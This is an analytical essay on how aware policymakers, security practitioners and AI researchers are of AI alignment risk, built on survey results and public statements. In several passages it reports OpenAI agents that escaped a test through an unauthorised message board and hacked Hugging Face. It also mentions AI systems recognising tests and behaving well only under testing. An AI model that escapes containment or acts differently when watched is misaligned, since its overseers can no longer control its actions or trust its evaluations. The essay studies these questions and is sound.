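Half of these respondents gave at least a one-in-three chance that AI will operate outside human control within a decade, but most thought extinction very unlikely within 50 years. One explanation is that they expect people to regain control, or expect an uncontrolled AI to do limited damage. Another is that "outside human control" could mean anything from a system that nobody can ever shut down to an agent that does something its operators didn't authorise and is switched off an hour later. An event of the second kind had already happened by the end of July, when the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. The very wide spread of answers suggests that respondents were not all picturing the same event.

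*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, said at the institute's launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A median of 33% does not support that. The report's foreword also claims that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions, or about 34 people, which is fewer than a third of the sample.

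The respondents were also unusual in that more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. The institute found them through its professional networks and suggestions from other participants, invited 350 people and paid $150 to those who finished. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who regard AI as an important issue. In the foreword, a retired general and the institute's chief executive write that they chose the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction, but a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias.

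The project was a partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also supported it. The think tank states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and many of the findings are of no obvious use to a campaign. Still, people who share the institute's concerns may have been more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questionnaire.

The survey's timing, by contrast, probably lowered the estimates. Tkeshelashvili pointed out at the launch event that it had closed just before the OpenAI incident, so the same people might have given higher estimates in August.

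Even this group worried more about misuse than misalignment. Asked to rank the top threats from AI to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries among their first three. AI-driven disinformation came next with 51%, and 39% chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the nearest of the leading answers to loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked the general public whether people or autonomous agents were the greater danger, respondents also more often chose people. National security staff spend their careers on threats from adversaries, so their ranking may reflect their jobs as much as their views of AI.

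In the open comments, a smaller group raised misalignment and the erosion of human oversight, and thought their profession was underrating both. Others did not consider AGI and superintelligence useful concepts, and some suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. These objections are informed, since they resemble those of sceptical academics and nobody could raise them without having heard the argument.

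### Local officials

The largest and most representative of these samples is also the oldest. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues worked with CivicPulse, a non-profit that draws random samples of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities. They surveyed 524 officials in 2022, before ChatGPT’s release, and 504 in 2023, after it.

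The share of officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Republicans moved most, from 43% to 68%. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37% thought it would be good and 35% thought it would be bad. A year later, 22% thought it would be good and 55% thought it would be bad.

But the survey cannot show whether alignment risk contributed to this. Hatz and colleagues asked about 17 possible effects of AI, including surveillance (which 83% expected to increase), misinformation, jobs, mental health and war between great powers, but not loss of control. The closest question was whether respondents supported regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", and 72% did. An official could support such regulation out of concern about biased hiring software rather than alignment.

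Just over half of the officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI (the paper gives both 52% and 54%), while 30% did. Feeling informed is a poor guide to being informed, but people who say they are uninformed can usually be believed. The officials answered when far fewer people used AI, so the share who feel uninformed may well be lower now.

### Too few staff, too little time

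British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly do constituency work, according to García Martínez. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly any office can spare someone to study AI. Most staffers who met ControlAI's advisers said they would like to learn more, and many blamed a lack of time.

There is some reason to believe parliamentarians who say they haven't had time to learn about AI, even though people also say this politely about things that don't interest them. Many with no known interest in AI answered an unsolicited email and sat through 45 minutes on the subject once somebody offered to explain it, and they welcomed the chance to ask what they called silly questions. This suggests they had been held back by the time and effort of learning about AI rather than by a decision not to.

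More hours would not solve the whole problem. Of the security specialists surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs, yet they still complained that senior officials lack technical expertise. They broadly agreed that the security establishment underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Specialists in any field tend to think their colleagues are behind, which is a reason to discount this view somewhat. But respondents also said, more concretely, that the government cannot test advanced AI systems independently and so has to take companies' claims about them on trust.

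### The bus service comes first

On alignment risk, MPs lack a clear problem, people who want it solved, and any idea of whom to call, all of which they would have if constituents could not get to work because there were too few buses. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", adding that someone could go home very aware and still not know what to do. García Martínez has since tried to mention practical steps earlier in the conversation.

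Local officials in the United States have even less reason to study the subject. Of those Hatz and colleagues asked, 57% said their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years.

Constituents can also make AI a higher priority for lawmakers. ControlAI provides a tool for writing to lawmakers, and its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By that estimate, an email was much less likely than a briefing to produce a signature, although the emails may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

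Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, so comparing them with MPs gives a rough check on how much constituency work matters. If it were the main obstacle, peers should have signed much more readily than MPs. They may have been slightly more willing. Of García Martínez's introductory briefings, 35% were with peers and 42% with MPs, but almost equal numbers from each house signed. The difference is small, the figures cover slightly different periods, and peers also have fewer staff, which would make them less likely to sign. This is weak evidence that constituency demands matter somewhat, and it doesn't support the idea that they are the main obstacle.

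### Whom officials hear from

Busy policymakers learn from the people who come to see them. lgonza and a co-author reviewed official records of British ministers' meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 and counted at least 530 meetings about AI across the government, 314 of them at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. At that department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside industry had 28 in total.

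The count has several limits:

- It covers ministers' declared meetings only. MPs do not have to disclose theirs, and the records also miss special advisers, informal contacts and most of the work of companies' in-house lobbyists.
- ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, so its own tally of about one ministerial meeting is not comparable with the industry's.
- The categories are not entirely clear. At 8.7 to 1, 28 meetings with outsiders would imply about 244 with industry, which leaves some 40 of the department's 314 in neither group, unless the authors counted voices and meetings differently.
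- Meeting companies is part of a technology minister's job, and the figures do not show what anyone said.

The last of these matters most for awareness. A minister who meets only AI companies may still hear about the risks, because the heads of several of them have publicly warned of extinction. Before calling for human control of AI in November 2026, the Prime Minister had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how worried they were. But most company representatives come to discuss other subjects. Several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

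People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, objected to this as a conflict of interest in a letter of 4 September 2026, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford's move could either reduce policymakers' awareness of alignment risk or increase it, since Anthropic is among the companies that talk most about alignment.

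Four companies employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by Mass_Driver's count: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. Only part of this effort concerned AI, since the first three also lobby on tax, competition and other issues. Some of the security specialists feared that such lobbying leads officials who cannot evaluate AI themselves to depend on the companies' account of it. One respondent described these officials as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality".

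Before the 2026 midterm elections, García Martínez wrote that technology companies and investors were also mobilising up to $200 million through two new super PACs to unseat politicians who seemed insufficiently supportive of AI development. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The $200 million was an upper limit on what the backers intended to spend, not a total of what they spent. Such spending gives members of Congress who know about alignment risk a reason to keep quiet, which makes officials look less aware than they are, though it does not stop them from learning about the risk.

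### What leaders were saying by November 2026

Ministers had talked about loss of control well before 2026. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them. He added that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He was publicly distinguishing misuse from misalignment at about the time when ControlAI estimates most parliamentarians had barely looked at AI.

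After the summer of 2026, more politicians were asking precise questions. In July, several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter to the AI minister, Onwurah asked what the government had discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing safety controls, and how confident it was in their testing. Asking this requires seeing the AI system itself as a possible source of danger.

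The same month, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill, which Sobel had introduced. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

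Such a refusal does not show that a government is unaware of the risk. The US Department of War went further in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, and judged that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". If the department meant alignment in the technical sense, it knew of the problem when it made that judgment.

Burnham's own language changed on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He also proposed four international guardrails, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people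 can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail fairly describes alignment in plain words, then adds a safeguard in case alignment fails. Misuse comes under a separate heading, so whoever wrote the list knew the difference between misuse and misalignment. The AI Security Institute (2026), the government's body for testing advanced AI, had also briefed Burnham specifically on the growing risks in a letter dated the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's leaders as telling Burnham that "no known methods" exist for making a model reliably behave the way its developers want. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham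 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This is good evidence that the centre of the British government knew of misalignment by late 2026. It is weaker evidence about Burnham personally, because officials help to write such statements, and weaker still about the several hundred MPs who have not signed or tabled anything. The announcement also came days after a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which Burnham thought AI tools had enabled, so some of the urgency may have come from concern about misuse.

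The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that month produced vaguer language. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December 2026, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries had agreed to keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement included this agreement.

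A leader could make these remarks without knowing anything about misalignment. Leaders might want AI under human control for the same reason they want the army under civilian control, which concerns who gives the orders. Alignment risk concerns whether the system carries out those orders as intended, and having a person in the loop does not guarantee that it will. For example, an officer could approve every strike, as Bessent's rule requires, on the advice of a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

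## What do AI researchers and scholars in other fields know?

Most AI researchers know at least a little about the alignment problem, but far fewer know the concepts behind it. When researchers were surveyed about what worried them most about AI, at most one in thirteen named alignment or extinction. There is much less evidence about scholars in other fields.

### Which concepts researchers know

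Field's survey is the most direct test of researchers' knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms included scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, and coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

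| Safety term | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

In the paper's results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or a fair amount, and another 16% knew a little about it. The remaining 63% had either only heard the term or never heard it. The published table combines these two answers, so the share who had never heard it could be anything up to 63%. The paper's abstract mistakenly states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

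These figures look less striking next to those for machine learning terms. Empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, is a basic principle of the respondents' own field, yet 43% had at most heard of it. By this measure, it was less well known than the alignment problem, though many of these respondents probably do it every week without using the name.

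People can also accept the idea behind instrumental convergence without being familiar with the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least 14% expected roughly what the thesis predicts but had at most heard its name.

Even researchers who publish on AI safety may rarely come across these concepts in their work. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of the subject, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, so the number of theorists may not have fallen. But newcomers who work on stopping chatbots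 from giving bomb-making instructions have little need to read agent foundations papers.

### Tool or agent?

Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give each group's average rating.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
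| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
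| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Some of these beliefs tend to go together. People who expected AIs to remain tools were more likely to think the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and believe researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

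Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the beliefs within each seem only loosely linked. The diagram of linked beliefs includes any pair with a correlation of at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also held beliefs from both sides. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% must have thought both. These beliefs are compatible, since a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously.

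### Does ignorance cause scepticism?

The respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

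The second difference could easily be chance, because only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence that well. The first difference is about three standard errors, but it depends partly on the safety researchers. There were probably seven of them, since their averages in the table are all multiples of one seventh. If so, their average of 1.29 on the off switch means their ratings add up to nine. None of them can have agreed, because one "agree" (a 4) and six ratings of 1 would add up to ten. All seven probably knew scalable oversight, in which case leaving them out raises the 15% to about 21% and shrinks the gap to 20 points, slightly under two standard errors.

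Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship for people who want to work on AI risk. Learning terms such as "scalable oversight" is presumably not why they applied. A student who becomes worried after watching an interview with a famous scientist, and then reads a textbook on alignment, is both concerned and well informed, but the reading did not cause the concern.

Most sceptics were unfamiliar with the concepts, but so were most other respondents. By the figures above, about 84% of those who expected AIs to be mere tools knew less than a fair amount about instrumental convergence, compared with 79% of all respondents.

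An older set of interviews provides a better test because the interviewer explained the argument to everyone. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. About 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Gates then presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

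Of the 40 or so researchers who had already heard of alignment, about 25 (63%) called the argument valid at some point in the conversation, as did 30 of the 57 or so who had not (53%). The gap is only about one standard error. Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* likewise describes the link between prior knowledge and sympathy for the arguments as weak, though fairly consistent across measures. Around 40% of the researchers never accepted the argument, even after someone explained it and answered questions about it. Some thought developers would catch such problems in testing or solve them in the normal course of their work.

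Whether people expected AGI at all did matter, and Gates concludes that expecting it is roughly a prerequisite for concern. This could also explain part of Field's correlation even if ignorance doesn't make people less concerned, because someone who thinks AGI will never arrive has little reason to worry or read about it.

The reverse of the ignorance theory is that worried people don't understand machine learning. Field found weak support for this, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms. But in the 2022 interviews, the researchers who accepted the arguments had more highly cited papers on average and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates did not correct these interview results for multiple comparisons, so they are weak evidence for either side.

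*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay by a writer who thinks the field does too little about AGI, attributes this inaction more to an unspoken assumption than to confident beliefs that AGI will go well or is far off. The assumption is that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until the evidence is overwhelming. The writer also thinks that good ideas about AGI have spread through the field strangely slowly, so ignorance may be part of the explanation too. This is one person's impression, but it fits the finding that many people both want researchers to be concerned and think the risks are overstated.

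Ignorance of the argument for alignment risk probably explains some scepticism. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AGI would develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". The respondent was rejecting a film plot, but the argument does not require a conscious machine. The interviews suggest, however, that even if every researcher learned the argument, a large minority would still reject it.

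### Five minutes of reading

Field also ran a small experiment that bears on this. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a short passage, and then rated them again. The survey software assigned each person one of four readings at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarising the worry about alignment
- part of Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
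- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of what AI might do in the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison

After reading, respondents were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The four readings had similar effects, though respondents found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. One respondent objected to a passage that extrapolated from past trends, saying that anyone who could predict the future that way would be rich from the stock market.

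Field takes the small changes as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. They may be, but this experiment was unlikely to show otherwise. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per reading. Ratings of whether the risks are overstated varied by about 1.2 points from person to person, so the difference between two groups' final averages has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points. To have a clearly detectable effect, a passage would have had to move its readers by roughly 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and few texts change a professional's mind that much in under five minutes. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is a more sensitive test.

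### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger survey, which University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. At first, the results seem to show that AI researchers worry little about alignment risk. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted by hand the 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

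| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Each answer could have up to three labels, so the last two rows may overlap. Together they cover between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers. A few related answers are under other labels in the full list, such as disempowerment (1.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%). The disempowerment label includes one person's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems gain agency. All five labels together cover at most 12% of answers.

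In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, calls the 3% result a clear corrective to media hype about extinction. Karanam also acknowledges that the figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

The survey is good evidence against the impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But their top worry shows what they prioritize, and very little about which other risks they are aware of. A researcher can know about the risk of extinction and still worry more about something else.

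For example, one respondent whose answer was filed under malicious use wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and said the worry was about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit. This person had plainly heard of the danger but put another one first. Some of the complaints about hype, such as that people treat AI as though they lived in a science-fiction film, also come from people who know the rogue AI story and dislike it.

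As in Gates's interviews, researchers' worries varied with their expectations about AGI. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that even among those who agreed, only 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment. The figure was 1% among those who disagreed, who were far more likely to name hype.

The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who opened the survey and started it. The team analysed answers from 4.3% of those invited, all of whom had published in English.

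### When someone puts the argument to them

AI Impacts, a research group with a particular interest in existential risk, has asked AI researchers directly about the danger since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, alongside earlier ones. Some participants read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI would carry out people's requests literally, even when the result is not what they wanted. In 2023, 54% of those who read it called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

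On another question, about half of respondents (51%) gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control future AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

These answers are compatible with UCL's 4.0%, just as a third of the public can name AI unprompted while three quarters express concern when asked. The AI Impacts survey asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. A catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh for extreme concern, behind false information, manipulation of public opinion and four others. More than 30% of respondents still thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, as was true of every scenario on the list. If the survey had let researchers name only one scenario, most of those respondents would not have been counted as concerned about this one.

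Between 2016 and 2023, the share of surveyed AI researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 70%. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three rounds of the survey, and the average fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. Researchers seem to have become more willing to treat AI safety as part of their field without becoming more pessimistic. In 2023, however, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

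The AI Impacts surveys have attracted two main objections. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having a special ability to see the future, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, pointed out in *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that AI Impacts did not recruit from the main AI ethics conferences. Both objections are reasonable. The first matters more when the 5% is used as a forecast than when it is used to judge whether researchers find the danger conceivable. The second probably means the survey somewhat overstates concern across AI research as a whole.

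Other surveys of the period also found that large minorities of researchers took the risk of catastrophe seriously. In a 2022 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Newer figures are scarce. The UCL paper came out in March 2026, but its answers were already nearly two years old. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent results. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in July 2025 that results from the group's 2024 survey "should be out soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them. All of these surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents said that AGI is too far away to worry about, and fewer might say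 so now.

### Safety and ethics as separate literatures

People who study the harms of AI are divided. AI safety research deals largely with controlling capable systems, and AI ethics research with fairness, accountability and harms that are already happening. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from about 102,000 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

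Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers together, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure would be about 50% if authors had chosen partners without regard to subject, so the divide is real. But it may be less deep than it first appears, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The published percentages are consistent only if every collaboration counted was between people on one side or the other, so they seem to have either left out this middle group or assigned each of its members to a side.

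They also describe the links between the communities as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one community to the other. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people in AI who write papers with a great many others.

Co-authorship is an indirect measure of knowledge, because an ethics scholar can read every paper on instrumental convergence without co-writing one with the people who study it. Citations would show more about who reads whom, but Roytburg and Miller chose not to use them because they consider them a noisy signal. They accept that their results show social separation rather than a lack of shared ideas.

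At least some of the distance between AI ethics and AI safety researchers is deliberate. Ethics researchers often object that attention to unlikely but extreme risks takes money, talent and concern away from people AI is harming now. Those who object this way know about the risk but dispute its priority. Safety researchers complain in turn that engineers can rarely learn what to change from calls for justice or inclusion.

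### Economists, biologists, philosophers and social scientists

None of the surveys above sampled economists, philosophers or biologists, so they cannot show how many people in those fields know the argument, and the other evidence is fragmentary.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys experts, including economists, every month about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. The forecasts can show what economists expect from AI, but not whether they could explain how a system comes to have a goal nobody chose.

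The closest figure for biologists comes from a 2022 forecasting study cited by Grace and colleagues. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. But the study grouped nuclear and biological specialists together, and people who study pandemics and nuclear war think about extinction more than the average biologist does.

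Some philosophers know the argument for AI alignment risk as well as anyone. Carlsmith gave it its standard form, and Thorstad and Tarsney have critically examined it premise by premise. But these three don't show what most philosophers know, and a specialist in Kant may know no more about reward functions than a member of the general public.

Social scientists who study technology have also engaged with the subject, often critically. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. The UCL team, who work in a department of science and technology studies, regard the risk as long-term and speculative and would prefer policymakers to focus on present harms. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that AI researchers want AI to reflect human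 values but pay no attention to social science research. If that is right, AI researchers could be unaware of what sociologists know about human values, just as sociologists are unaware of instrumental convergence.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor know the arguments about AI alignment risk well and still reject the conclusion. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known attempt to set out a complete alternative. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human direction.

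Much of their case rests on the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, banks and armies then have to redesign their work around it, train people and satisfy regulators, which takes longest where mistakes are most dangerous. They therefore expect society to have time to find and correct faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine would need power before it could turn the world into paper clips, as in the classic story. Organisations usually give a system control over important matters only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so they expect that a system that took its instructions disastrously literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They accept that a system might behave well only while people are testing it, but they treat this as an engineering problem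 on which researchers can make progress. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They would therefore rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who may build advanced AI, since such restrictions could concentrate power in a few hands.

The AI Futures Project disputes the slow timetable in its reply. People have taken up chatbots very quickly, often using them at work before their employers had decided whether to allow it. Companies or governments that fear losing to a rival may hand over authority to an AI system before they have good reason to trust the system. The AI Futures Project also objects to setting speculative risks aside, since uncertainty about whether a danger is real doesn't show that it is small.

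Evidence since then mainly challenges the idea that AI will have to earn trust. Testing a system before trusting it works badly if the system can tell when it is being tested, and the UN panel found that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 also suggests that restricting what a system can access is harder than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the agents broke into one company, which is far short of disempowering humanity, and that engineers learn to contain a technology from failures like this.

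O'Donovan and colleagues borrow the word "normal" and conclude that AI researchers tend to see AI this way. Their data do not establish this, and the survey did not ask researchers whether they expect people to stay in control. Worrying most about misinformation fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and Carlsmith's, since someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance may still find the fake videos already in circulation more pressing.

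## Is the argument too long to travel?

The argument for alignment risk has six steps, most of them new to anyone who has not read about AI. Its length probably helps explain why so few people can describe how a system might acquire a goal nobody gave it. It is a much weaker explanation for why some people are not worried, because most Americans say they are worried without having followed the steps.

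### One step back when the listener needs three

Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and an argument's conclusion. The idea comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about alignment risk. The essay is about explanation in general and argues that people systematically underestimate these distances.

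Yudkowsky's explanation is evolutionary. Human ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why people should drink water. An explainer hardly ever had to introduce two new concepts at once. If someone made a claim with no obvious support, the others could safely conclude that the speaker was a liar or an idiot, because nobody in the band had a body of knowledge the rest had never heard of.

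According to Yudkowsky, people still talk and listen as if they lived in such a band. When an explanation fails, he usually finds that the explainer has gone back one step but needed to go back at least two. A biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists know from the history of their field how much simple explanations can achieve. Other people hear only a mildly interesting remark, so they think the biologist is arrogant and the biologist thinks they are stupid.

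The evolutionary story is a guess. Yudkowsky cites no evidence about how hunter-gatherers explained things, and a skilled tracker or healer presumably knew a lot that took years to teach. But the claim about explainers doesn't depend on this story, and experiments give it better support.

### Three songs out of 120

Psychologists call a similar problem the curse of knowledge. Academy 4SC's *Curse of Knowledge* traces the term to a 1989 article by the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber. Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, ran the best-known demonstration a year later. As Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* describes it, each "tapper" tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would get half the songs right, but listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5%.

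In Stanford Magazine's *Getting Attention* (2007), the organisational psychologist Chip Heath and his brother Dan explain that knowing the song's title made it impossible for tappers to imagine not knowing it. The same bias appears with plain facts. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* summarises an experiment in which people estimated how many others would know facts that about half of people knew. Those who knew a fact overestimated how many others did.

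The factor of 20 should not be applied to AI. A rhythm without a melody is often too little to identify a song, however good the tapper, whereas a person explaining alignment can use words and answer questions. But the explainer is worse off in one respect, because misunderstandings are harder to notice. Listeners know when they can't name a tune, but someone who hears that an AI system might resist being switched off may picture a resentful robot and nod, leaving both people thinking the explanation worked.

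### The arithmetic of a long argument

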